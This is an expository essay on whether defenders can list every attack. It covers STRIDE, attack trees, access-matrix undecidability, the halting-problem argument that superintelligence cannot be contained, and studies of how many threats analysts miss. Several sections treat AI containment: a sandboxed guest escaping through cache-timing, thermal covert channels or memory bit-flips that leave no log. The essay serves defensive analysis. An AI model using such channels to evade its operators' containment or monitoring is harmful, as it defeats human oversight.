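# Can defenders list every attack? Threat enumeration, unforeseen attack surfaces and the containment of AI systems

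## What it would mean to list every attack

Threat enumeration is the part of computer security in which people list the ways someone could attack a system, ideally before they build it. It is part of threat modelling, which *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes with four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. The list answers the second question. Whether it can be complete matters most when the possible attacker is already inside the system, such as malware under study or an AI system whose operators cannot be sure what it will try.

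In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a secure system has to meet a negative requirement, which is to prevent all unauthorized use of information. Anyone can check that a payroll program prints the payroll, but proving that nobody can misuse the payroll data requires showing that one has anticipated every possible threat.

An attack is a deliberate attempt to harm a system or to get something from it that its owner does not want to give. Mantel and Probst, in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, define it formally as a finite, non-empty sequence of actions by the attacker, such as fitting a card reader to a cash machine, reading a card's data, installing a camera and reading the PIN off the keypad. An attack class is a general method of attack, such as timing a computation, and an attack instance is one use of that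 method against one system. A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about what the defender protects, who the attacker is, and what the attacker can do.

A system's attack surface is every point at which an attacker can affect it or learn something from it. The US standards institute, NIST, defines it slightly differently, as the set of points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. This definition assumes that someone has drawn the boundary in the right place.

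A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect through which a system reveals information or through which someone can influence it. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a program deliberately uses to pass information. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program inside it can reach, and a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who maintain the software. Containment means keeping an AI system's effects within limits set by its operators, whatever the system tries to do. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described a narrower version, which they called confinement, in which a borrowed program can use some data but cannot release them.

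### How analysts make the list

The best-known method is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, introduced at Microsoft. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which breaks one property that a secure system should have. The analyst starts by drawing a data-flow diagram, a sketch with symbols for processes (running programs), data stores (files, databases), data flows (arrows between them) and interactors (people or outside systems), plus dotted lines called trust boundaries, which separate the parts the defender trusts from the parts the defender does not. Then the analyst goes round the diagram element by element. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, give the pairings that Microsoft used:

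| Threat | Property it breaks | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Authentication | Processes, interactors |
| Tampering | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation (acting, then denying it) | Non-repudiation | Processes, interactors |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
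| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Processes |

This method is appealing because non-experts can use it to enumerate threats (Shostack, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*). A university chapter revised in October 2025, *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology*, still teaches it. However, the list grows quickly as the system grows, and *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) reports that analysts using STRIDE also miss a fair number of threats.

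An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal at the top, which the analyst splits into subgoals until the leaves are actions someone could carry out. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the idea to threat logic trees, which Weiss published in 1991 and modelled on the fault trees of safety engineering. The best-known version comes from *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), which uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so they sit under an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud, so those two steps sit under an AND node.

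If every leaf of the tree has a cost, an AND node costs the sum of its children, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child. Mantel and Probst give an equally exact definition of the connectives in terms of sequences. The attacks under an OR node are the union of the attacks under its children, and those under an AND node are all the ways of interleaving one attack from each child. Their cash-machine subtree for obtaining a card and PIN has exactly four attacks.

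The tree therefore lists only the attacks the analyst put in. Schneier's instructions for building one are to try to think of all attacks, hand the tree to someone else, and repeat, perhaps for months, and he grants that one may always have forgotten something. Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, similarly argues that attack trees give depth but little discovery, since the analyst must already know the goal of the attack before drawing the tree. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Trees*, ends each of his worked trees with a node marked "other", which he says makes the tree "technically complete", but the node gives a defender nothing to block.

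### A virtual machine with one shared folder

For example, an operator who wants to run a program she does not trust might put it in a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a whole computer. The program inside (the guest) runs as if on its own hardware, while the real computer (the host) allocates memory and processor time. The guest needs to deliver results, so the operator gives it one folder that the host can also read.

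On the diagram the guest becomes an interactor. Hernan and colleagues recommend this for anything on the far side of a trust boundary, because an attacker there is free to do anything at all. On the host's side stand a file-sharing service that handles the guest's requests, the folder, a document viewer, and the operator. Four data flows join them in a line. With two interactors, two processes, one data store and four flows, the STRIDE pairings produce 4 + 12 + 3 + 12 = 31 questions. A few of the answers:

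| Element | A threat the analyst might write down |
|---|---|
| Guest | Another program poses as the guest and writes to the folder (spoofing) |
| File-sharing service | A request for a path outside the folder returns one of the host's private files (information disclosure) |
| File-sharing service | A malformed request makes the service run the guest's code with the host's rights (elevation of privilege) |
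| Shared folder | The guest fills the disk (denial of service) |
| Document viewer | A crafted file takes over the viewer when the operator opens it (elevation of privilege) |
| Data flow to the viewer | Another program on the host alters a file on its way (tampering) |

An operator who acted on this list would be much safer than one who had not made it. But guest and host also share a processor, memory chips and a power supply, none of which appears on the diagram. The processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. A guest that times its own memory reads can sometimes infer from the slow ones what the host has been doing. The guest can also send a message by alternating between heavy computation and idleness, which warms and cools the processor in a pattern that a cooperating program with access to a temperature sensor can read. On some memory chips, repeatedly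 reading one row of cells flips bits in the neighbouring row, which may belong to the host. In each case the guest only reads its own memory and runs its own calculations, which it is allowed to do, and no file passes through the folder.

An analyst who already knows about caches can write "timing leak" under information disclosure, or draw the cache as another data store, but the notation does not prompt either step. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Security Threat Modeling*. A data-flow diagram describes a system at a single level of abstraction, with no way to record that a component relies on a layer beneath it. It also has no proper place for deployment, meaning which process runs on which physical machine. As they put it, "you can only reason about what you can express". They want a richer modelling language, but concede that fewer people would find it easy to use.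 Such a language would help with layers that its designers had thought to include.

### What a list leaves out

The gaps in the virtual-machine list differ in kind, and they call for different remedies.

The least serious gap in a list of attacks is a new instance of a known class. Suppose the file-sharing service mishandles file names of exactly 256 characters, and nobody has noticed. No list contains this zero-day, but the list does include its class, "a malformed request makes the service run the guest's code". A defence against the whole class, such as running the service with almost no rights, limits the damage even if the flaw is never found.

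A list can also contain every weakness and still miss an attack that combines them. For example, one flaw might let the guest learn where the service keeps a variable in memory, and another might let it overwrite a single value if it knows the address. Each might get a low rating alone, but together they may let the guest take over the host. Hernan and colleagues mention leaked memory addresses as a step in such attacks, and they admit more generally that they cannot show that components which individually resist a threat still resist it when combined. Twenty known weaknesses form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million combinations in all, without counting the different orders of steps. Similarly, Beyer finds that mainstream methods do not model several people acting together, although many safeguards depend on two approvers not colluding.

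An attack belongs to an unknown class when nothing on the list suggests it and no listed defence was designed with it in mind. The timing leak is one example for an analyst who has never heard of cache timing. STRIDE's "information disclosure" includes every leak, so in a sense this one is already on the list, as it would be under Shostack's "other". But STRIDE's categories describe what an attack achieves, and a defender also needs to know how it works to stop it.

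### Complete for the model, complete for the machine

In one sense, complete lists of attacks do exist. If a system is described as a set of states and the permitted steps between them, and some states are marked as breaches, then "every attack" means precisely every sequence of permitted steps from a starting state to a marked one. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018) uses a proof-checking program to prove theorems about such models. Every valid attack tree corresponds to a real path to the breach. If the set of starting states is finite and non-empty, and a path to the breach exists, then a valid tree for it also exists. *Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) likewise judges how well a tree fits an attacker's goal relative to a given finite model of the system.

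A list of attacks is relatively complete if it covers every attack expressible in a given model of the system, though it may miss attacks on the real system. For example, a model of the shared folder whose steps are "read", "write" and "rename" may have a complete list of attacks, but none of them will involve timing because the model contains no clock.

A list of attacks on the real machine would be complete only if the model also omitted nothing an attacker can use, and no proof inside the model can establish that. Mantel and Probst advise that a behavioural model must capture all aspects of a scenario relevant to the attacks under consideration. This advice is sensible but circular, because the analyst has to know the attacks to know which aspects are relevant.

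A defender can also state a security property and prove that it holds for every behaviour the model of the system allows, without listing attacks. One such property is "whatever the guest does, it learns nothing about the host's files outside the folder". Because the proof covers every possible sequence of requests, it also covers instances and combinations of attacks that nobody listed, provided they occur within the model. Beyer recommends that analysts begin by stating such properties, which he calls invariants, and observes that existing methods seldom require this. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults applies a similar idea to everyday design: a system should grant access only where a rule permits it, so that it refuses requests nobody foresaw.

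The proof still covers only what the model includes. If the model has no clock, the theorem about the host's files can be true while the guest works out their contents from cache timing. The proof helps defenders because it gives them a written set of assumptions about the hardware that they can at least test, whereas trying to think of every attack has no natural stopping point.

### An attacker who keeps looking

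The rule for OR nodes gives a first answer to how much safer an operator is after blocking nearly every attack. The attacker can still use the cheapest alternative left, so that alternative sets the cost of the whole attack. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the employee is paid enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of the whole attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats. Adding a missing alternative to an OR node can lower the minimum but never raise it. So if the costs on the leaves are right, a tree with missing alternatives either gets the cost of an attack right or overstates it.

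Repeated attempts make a successful attack more likely. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a defence stops 99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent after a hundred attempts and more than 99 percent after five hundred. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the risk if every attempt fails for the same sound reason, and understates it if the attacker learns from each failure. Hernan and colleagues warn designers against dismissing a fault because it has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring by accident, since an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it and will search for longer than they imagine.

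How long an attacker will search is therefore an assumption in the threat model and should be listed with the others. Schneier's bored graduate students eventually stop searching, but a program inside a virtual machine can continue for as long as the operator leaves it running. The operator can end the search early if she notices it. A guest that sends malformed requests to the file-sharing service will probably leave errors in a log, but one that times its own memory reads leaves none there.

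## What mathematics says about complete lists

An operator who might not notice an attacker searching for a weakness would like to know in advance that there is none to find. Whether a weakness exists is a precise question if the system is described as a set of states and permitted steps. Some of the answers are discouraging, but they apply more narrowly than they first appear to, and a good deal depends on their assumptions.

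### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models an operating system's records of who may do what as a table called the access matrix. Each subject (an active party, such as a running program) has a row, and each object (a file, or another subject) has a column. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object, such as read, write or own.

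The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a short series of basic operations. Each operation adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it.

A command leaks a right if it puts that right into a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for the right if some sequence of commands ends in a leak. Many leaks are harmless, since people share files on purpose, so Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether it is safe. In the virtual machine with one shared folder, an attack would be a sequence of commands that puts "read" in the guest's cell for one of the host's private files. A complete list would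 contain every such sequence.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every set of commands and starting matrix, whether a right can leak. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Determining whether such a machine will ever stop is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no algorithm can solve it for every machine and input. In the proof, each cell of the tape is represented by a subject that owns the next subject along. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and one more right marks where the machine is reading and what state it is in. Each move of the machine becomes a command that swaps a few of these rights,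 and a command creates a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could always predict leaks could also solve the halting problem. The result is surprising because the commands have no loops and do no arithmetic.

A program can still list the attacks by trying every sequence of one command, then every sequence of two, and so on. It eventually prints each sequence that ends in a leak. If no right can leak, it runs forever and prints nothing. The operator has no general way to know that the list has ended, or that an empty list will stay empty.

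The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects, which no real computer has. If nobody can create anything, there are finitely many matrices and a program can check them all, though this may take a long time. Suppose the shared-folder system has four subjects (guest, file-sharing service, document viewer and operator), two further objects (the folder and one private file) and three kinds of right. Its matrix has 24 cells and 72 yes-or-no entries, which allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ different matrices. Harrison and colleagues showed that when nothing can be created, the question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest that a computer can answer with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Such questions probably take exponential time in the worst case.

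They also found that an algorithm can decide the restricted case of what they call mono-operational systems, in which every command performs a single basic operation. A command can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so removing rights seems never to help an attacker. A command that creates a subject cannot also give it rights, so one new subject is as useful as many. They therefore put the shortest leak at no more than *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands, for *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects. For the shared folder, the limit is 106 commands.

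In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 paper's proof about how hard the mono-operational case is. The proof wrongly assumed that removals never matter. For example, if one command removes a right and another restores it, the 1976 definition counts a leak, but there is no leak if the removal is skipped. They offer a correction, and the case is still decidable, but the bound of 106 should not be taken as exact.

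Few real systems are mono-operational, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. However, a textbook chapter, *Foundational Results*, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues concluded only that people who verify operating systems must work on restricted classes or individual cases, and that these people had probably realised this already.

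### A program that stops and then does harm

Forty years later, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied the halting problem to AI. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. The paper defines containing one as stopping a program R with input D whenever it would harm humans and letting it run otherwise. A controller therefore needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether the program would cause harm. The paper's argument that no such procedure exists goes as follows.

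1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if that run ever ends, carries out some action that harms humans and takes a finite time.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops on I.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input. If the answer is yes, T stops. If it is no, T runs forever.
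5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

To extend this to superintelligence, they also assume that such a machine can simulate any program, that its input may contain any program, and that it has at least one harmful action available. Under these assumptions, the reasoning is valid and a perfect judge of harm is impossible.

Most operators do not need to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones perfectly. Alfonseca and colleagues require the controller to let every harmless run go ahead, whereas containment in the ordinary sense only requires that the program's effects stay within limits. An operator who unplugs the network cable blocks harmful messages without having to predict what the program would have sent. She also loses the harmless messages, and practical designs for containing AI mostly try to keep that loss tolerable.

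### What the halting argument leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it doesn't imply that any particular program is beyond analysis. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but he grants that people can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses from its source code. His argument rests on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He defends this choice by saying that the worst case shows how many resources a full solution would need. But an operator can sometimes choose to run a system that is easier to verify.

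This reply is weaker than it looks, because HaltHarm is itself one fixed program, only a few lines long. The difficulty comes entirely from its input, which may contain any program. Harrison and colleagues similarly showed that, for one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can decide safety from every starting matrix. An AI agent that writes and runs code is more like HaltHarm than like a noughts-and-crosses program. Its operator cannot expect any procedure to predict the effect of everything the agent might run, so she has to limit what it can run or what the code can reach.

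Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to a different part of Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, their use of Rice's theorem. They state the theorem as follows: every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, where non-trivial means that some machines have the property and some do not. Fox points out that the theorem covers only properties of the function a machine computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Having exactly ten states, for example, is a non-trivial property, but anyone can check it by counting. He therefore concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is contained, or moral, is not necessarily impossible.

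Fox's distinction matters for side channels. Two programs can compute the same function in different amounts of time, so whether a program leaks a secret through its timing is not a property of the function. Rice's theorem therefore does not settle whether an algorithm can decide if a program has such a leak. This only removes one proof of impossibility and does not provide a method for finding leaks. It also does not affect HaltHarm, which does not use Rice's theorem.

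Limiting how long a program may run makes its behavior on a known input decidable, so the theorem no longer applies. If the operator stops every program after a million steps, she can find out what one will do with that input by running it for a million steps in isolation. But this is useful only when the limit is small and the inputs are few. A program that takes 300 bits of input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, and small programs can run for a very long time. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six that takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. The isolated test must also imitate the world well enough to show the harm, which is assumed in the theorem.

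The operator can also restrict the language. If the number of times each loop repeats must be fixed in advance, every program stops, and the halting problem disappears. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a program has some desired property, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains. They think this rules out formal verification for superintelligence, because machines that help with epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the world and use an unrestricted language. That is a prediction about which machines will be useful, and the theorem does not support it. The prediction may well be right about the whole system, but it is less convincing about the small programs that stand between the system and the world, such as the one that decides whether a file may leave the folder.

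A checker can also avoid the theorem by accepting only programs it can prove safe and rejecting the rest. Every program it accepts is safe, but it must also reject some safe programs, because the theorem rules out a checker that classifies every program correctly. In the extreme case, it rejects every program and is useless.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether people can write useful programs that pass. Harrison and colleagues give an encouraging precedent from programming-language grammars. A grammar is ambiguous if some line of code has two readings, and no algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar. However, a test called LR(*k*) passes only unambiguous grammars, though it also rejects some of them. Most programming languages have a grammar that passes, so the test is very useful. Harrison and colleagues looked for a similarly convenient class of protection systems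 but did not find one.

### Attacks missing from a tree

All of this concerns whether any attack exists, but an analyst who has already drawn an attack tree may only want to know whether it leaves something out. *Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks* (Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, 2019) makes this question precise by comparing the tree with a model of the system. The model is a finite set of states joined by steps, which are labelled with the attacker's actions. Each attack in the tree that the system allows becomes a path through these states, and the others drop out because they have no corresponding path.

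The next step is to collect every path that starts where some listed attack starts, ends where some listed attack ends, and visits no state twice. Any of these paths that the tree does not cover is a missing attack.

Their example is a building with two alarms. When both are on, an intruder can disable alarm 1 and then alarm 2, disable them in the reverse order, or cut the power and silence both at once. Suppose the tree contains only the action "disable alarm 1". It covers two paths, since the intruder can do this with alarm 2 either on or off. Five paths, including these two, start where one of the two starts and end where one of them ends, so the method flags the other three. One of the three is the power cut, which a defender who had protected only alarm 1 would want to know about.

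Pinchinat and colleagues leave experts to decide whether each flagged path is an attack, and present the flags as warnings against human error. The calculation can also be slow. Deciding whether a tree covers a given sequence of actions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether any attack is missing is at least as hard as deciding whether a tree fails to cover a given sequence.

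A tree that passes the test can still omit attacks that are missing from the model, and even some that the model contains. If nobody modelled the backup battery, no path involves it. The test also never flags a path that ends somewhere no listed attack ends, even if the model contains that path. For example, if every attack in a tree for the shared folder ends with the guest in control of the host, the test won't flag a path that ends with the guest merely knowing the host's password. The method can help an analyst who has named the right goals find overlooked routes to them, but not overlooked goals.

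### Certifying complicated behaviour

Two papers from 2026 address these limits for AI systems. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) considers a verifier designed to prove, case by case, that an AI system has followed a policy. Each case is a string of bits, *x*, that records the input, the output and the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the results themselves.

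Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant cases make up at least some fixed fraction of all strings of that length. This is reasonable if the inputs are camera images full of random noise and the encoding wastes few bits. The assumption implies that some compliant cases are very complex, because there are too few short programs to print them all. He also assumes that the verifier proves only true statements and that a computer can list its proofs one by one. Any ordinary proof system that is sound meets both conditions.

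He proved that for every such verifier, once *n* is large enough, the verifier can prove no statement of the form "*x* complies with the policy, and *K*(*x*) is greater than *n*". Suppose instead that it could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. Then a program could search the proofs for one of this form and print its *x*. The program must contain the verifier, which has a fixed size, and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits. For large *n* the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a string that supposedly no program of *n* bits or fewer can print.

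Hasan's proof is sound, but it does not support his conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The contradiction comes entirely from the part of the statement about complexity, which a safety verifier has no reason to prove. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay below 50 kilometres per hour, and a case consists of a million random bits of sensor data and the output "30". The case is extremely complex, but a verifier can certify it by comparing two numbers. If a program can check compliance with a policy, a verifier that can follow the program's steps can certify every compliant case, however complex.

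Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. The proposal is sensible, but it relies on complex cases having proofs that a fixed checker accepts, so the theorem can hardly be the reason to adopt it.

### Repairing a surface that keeps growing

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) are more optimistic in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, because the defender in their model can keep changing the defence. In each round, testers look for attacks and the defender repairs whatever they find. They contrast this with Vassilev's proof that no fixed set of guardrails protects an AI system against every possible attack.

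A defender will eventually cover a finite attack surface, with probability 1, if three assumptions hold: every unrepaired attack has at least some fixed positive chance, ε, of being found in each round, every attack that testers find is repaired by the next round, and no later change undoes a repair. If there are *N* attacks, the chance that any remain after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ. With a thousand attacks and a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each per round, about 11,500 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure of having covered them all. Having a thousand times as many attacks would raise this only to about 18,400 rounds, whereas making each attack ten times less likely to be found would raise it to about 115,000. The number of rounds needed therefore depends much more on how hard the hardest attack is to find than on how many attacks there are.

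Blocking a whole family of attacks at once greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose there are a million attacks in a thousand families of equal size, and testers try one attack at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack they tried, blocking every attack takes about 14.4 million rounds on average. If each repair blocks the whole family, the average falls to about 7,500 rounds.

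Majumdar and Chavan then let the attack surface grow, as it does when a language model accepts longer conversations, which leave room for attacks that did not fit before. Under similar assumptions, the defender eventually covers each particular attack, but there may never be a time when all of them are covered. Suppose the defender repairs attack 1 in round 1, attack 2 in round 2 and so on through an endless list. Each attack is eventually repaired, but after any round infinitely many are still open, and an attacker needs only one of them.

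Testers will eventually find an attack even if their chance of finding it shrinks over time, provided it does not shrink too fast. A chance of 1/*t* in round *t* is enough. If the chance is 1/*t*² from the second round onwards, there is a 50 percent chance that they never find it.

Real defenders meet these assumptions only in part. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that further training can weaken a language model's earlier safeguards, so repairs do not always last. They propose testing every update against a growing collection of past attacks, which is good practice but shows only that those attacks still fail. The assumption about discovery is a bigger problem. Testers who have never thought of timing a processor's cache may have no chance of finding a cache attack in any round, and then the theorem does not apply to that attack. Defenders cannot measure ε for attacks that nobody has thought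 of.

The paper takes its title from a separate part, a game in which an attacker and a defender race to find a single vulnerability. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender first pays for a rate of discovery, *m*, and a rate of repair after a break-in, μ. The attacker then decides how hard to search. If *v* is the attacker's gain per unit of time inside, *r* is how productive its search is, and *c* is its cost per unit of effort, the attacker gives up exactly when *m*μ is at least *vr*/*c*. With *v* = 4 and everything else equal to 1, the attacker searches and gets in with probability 1/2. Doubling both of the defender's rates raises *m*μ to 4, which meets the threshold, so the attacker gives up.

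Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers as illustrations and did not fit them to data. The formula assumes that searching has a cost for the attacker. A program running on the operator's own machine may have no such cost, and as *c* approaches zero, the level of defence needed to deter it grows without limit. The formula also assumes that the defender has some chance of finding the vulnerability first. As *m* approaches zero, fast repair alone cannot deter the attacker, although it still shortens the break-in.

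### What the proofs take for granted

None of these models includes the cache attack on the shared folder. In the access matrix, no command puts "read" into the guest's cell for the private file, so an algorithm that reports the matrix as safe is correct about the matrix. An attack tree has a path through the cache only if someone drew one. Hasan's record of a case contains the input and the output, but not how long the system took to produce the output.

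Even the HaltHarm argument depends on an assumption of this kind. Alfonseca and colleagues say that running T harms nobody because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. That is true of the mathematical object, but running T on a real processor takes time, uses power, gives off heat and changes the contents of the cache. Their proof that a perfect judge is impossible needs the assumption only for the mathematical object, so these effects don't weaken it. However, an operator who relied on the same assumption to contain a program could be badly wrong.

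An analyst who learns of an effect can add it to the model, but analysts still have to decide which effects to leave out, because simulating every atom in a processor is far out of reach even with the known laws of physics. Fox defends the view that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical process can, and if he is right, a whole computer could in principle be simulated as a physical object. But he also notes that nobody yet knows the full laws of physics and perhaps nobody ever will.

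That decision is a judgement about the machine and needs evidence from measuring it, which a proof about the model cannot supply. Researchers have attacked systems that had correct security proofs by using effects the proofs did not cover. Yampolskiy similarly admits of his own method, reasoning from the worst case, that the worst case an analyst can describe may leave out dangers the analyst does not know about.

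## How much analysts and bug hunters miss

Researchers have measured how much analysts overlook by having several teams look for threats to the same system and comparing their lists with one that experts prepared. They usually report precision, the share of a team's reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of the existing threats that the team reported. If a system has 40 threats and a team reports ten, eight of them correct, the team's precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.2.

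### Students with a catalogue in front of them

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, measured both numbers for STRIDE, the method that checks each element of a diagram for up to six kinds of threat. Over three years, the researchers observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students worked in teams of about four on a newspaper publisher's system for producing and selling digital editions. They had three lectures and a four-hour lab, reportedly more training than most practitioners at Microsoft get, and then about ten days to finish at home.

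Each team used a catalogue of threat trees, in which each leaf describes a kind of threat. Before marking, two security experts decided which leaves applied to this system, about 60 for most teams. A team got credit for a leaf if it gave one realistic example anywhere in the diagram, so a miss meant it had given no realistic example of that kind of threat.

In the first two years, 41 students formed ten teams. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. One team raised the average recall by finding 53 of its 55 threats, while the median team found only about a quarter. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already checked who users were and what they could do. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31, although only one expert marked that year's work.

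All the threats counted as missed were in the catalogue that the students had to use. The study therefore measured how thoroughly people work through a known list, and it gives little evidence of how well they imagine new attacks. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. They had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the students, since the catalogue has 16 leaves for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service. Teams missed almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found.

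The teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task, but those that spent longest did not reliably find more threats. The students rated every step as easy or normal in difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them. This is weak evidence because there were only ten teams, but it suggests that an analyst's sense of having finished is a poor guide to whether the list is complete.

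Misses of this kind are fairly easy to remedy. A program can check every entry in a catalogue, and several teams can pool their lists. If each team independently had a 36 percent chance of finding each threat, two teams together would find 59 percent and five would find 89 percent. Real teams probably do worse, because they tend to find the same easy threats.

The exercise was still useful to the students. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams assumed the system had some way of checking users' identities. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. Scandariato and colleagues call this a preliminary observation about four teams.

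### When the marking changes the score

Analysts commonly apply STRIDE either to each element of the diagram alone or to pairs of elements that interact. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested both versions in a controlled experiment. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 master's students in 22 teams, who analysed a remote home-monitoring system.

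In the original experiment, with 110 students, precision was 0.62 for the version that examines one element at a time and 0.58 for the version that examines interactions. In the replication, it was 0.40 and 0.43, respectively. The difference in precision was not significant in either experiment. The original experiment did find a significant difference in recall, but the replication can't confirm it because Mbaka and Tuma did not count missed threats.

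Much of the fall in precision between the two experiments may come from their different conditions. The replication used pairs of students with about two hours for the analysis, while the original used larger teams with about four. Mbaka and Tuma also counted a threat as incorrect if the team left out its description or its assumptions. One team repeatedly left these out and produced 63 of the 135 incorrect threats in its group. Still, the average team found only five or six correct threats. Two teams found none, and lenient marking of other teams' work would not change that.

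A method that examines elements one at a time may miss threats that arise between them. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*, studied this in a software engineering course at Purdue University. Students who had learned only STRIDE tended to concentrate on threats to single components and discount threats to the whole system. Students who also had a lecture on how the parts of a system affect each other addressed both.

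However, the two groups took the course in different academic terms. The later students also had a tool that suggested threats automatically, and their assignment asked them to explain their choices in more detail. Any of these changes could have produced the difference. It is still plausible that data-flow diagrams helped, because they present a system as a set of parts to check.

### Two teams at each of two firms

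Students may not be representative of professionals. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, studied working engineers at two automotive firms. At the first, seven people with experience of threat analysis examined a system for updating a truck's software from a phone. At the second, six engineers with little security background examined a platform for testing self-driving components. At each firm, one team used STRIDE and another used a variant called eSTRIDE. In eSTRIDE, analysts first decide which assets matter most, then follow them through the diagram and skip the kinds of threat that matter less for those assets.

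At the first firm, the STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, but only 6 were the same. At the second, the STRIDE team found 40 and the eSTRIDE team 32, with 14 in common. At both firms, at least half of the threats each team found were missing from the other team's list. The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats, 8 against 4 at the first firm and 15 against 6 at the second. Each firm had only one team per method, so this difference might reflect the people as much as the method.

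An earlier version of the study, also called *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), reports that the experienced analysts on the first firm's STRIDE team missed four high-priority threats that the other team found. They had looked in the right place each time but found no way to attack, and wrote comments such as "Repudiation is not a problem." A more complete checklist would not have helped, because the team had already considered and rejected each item.

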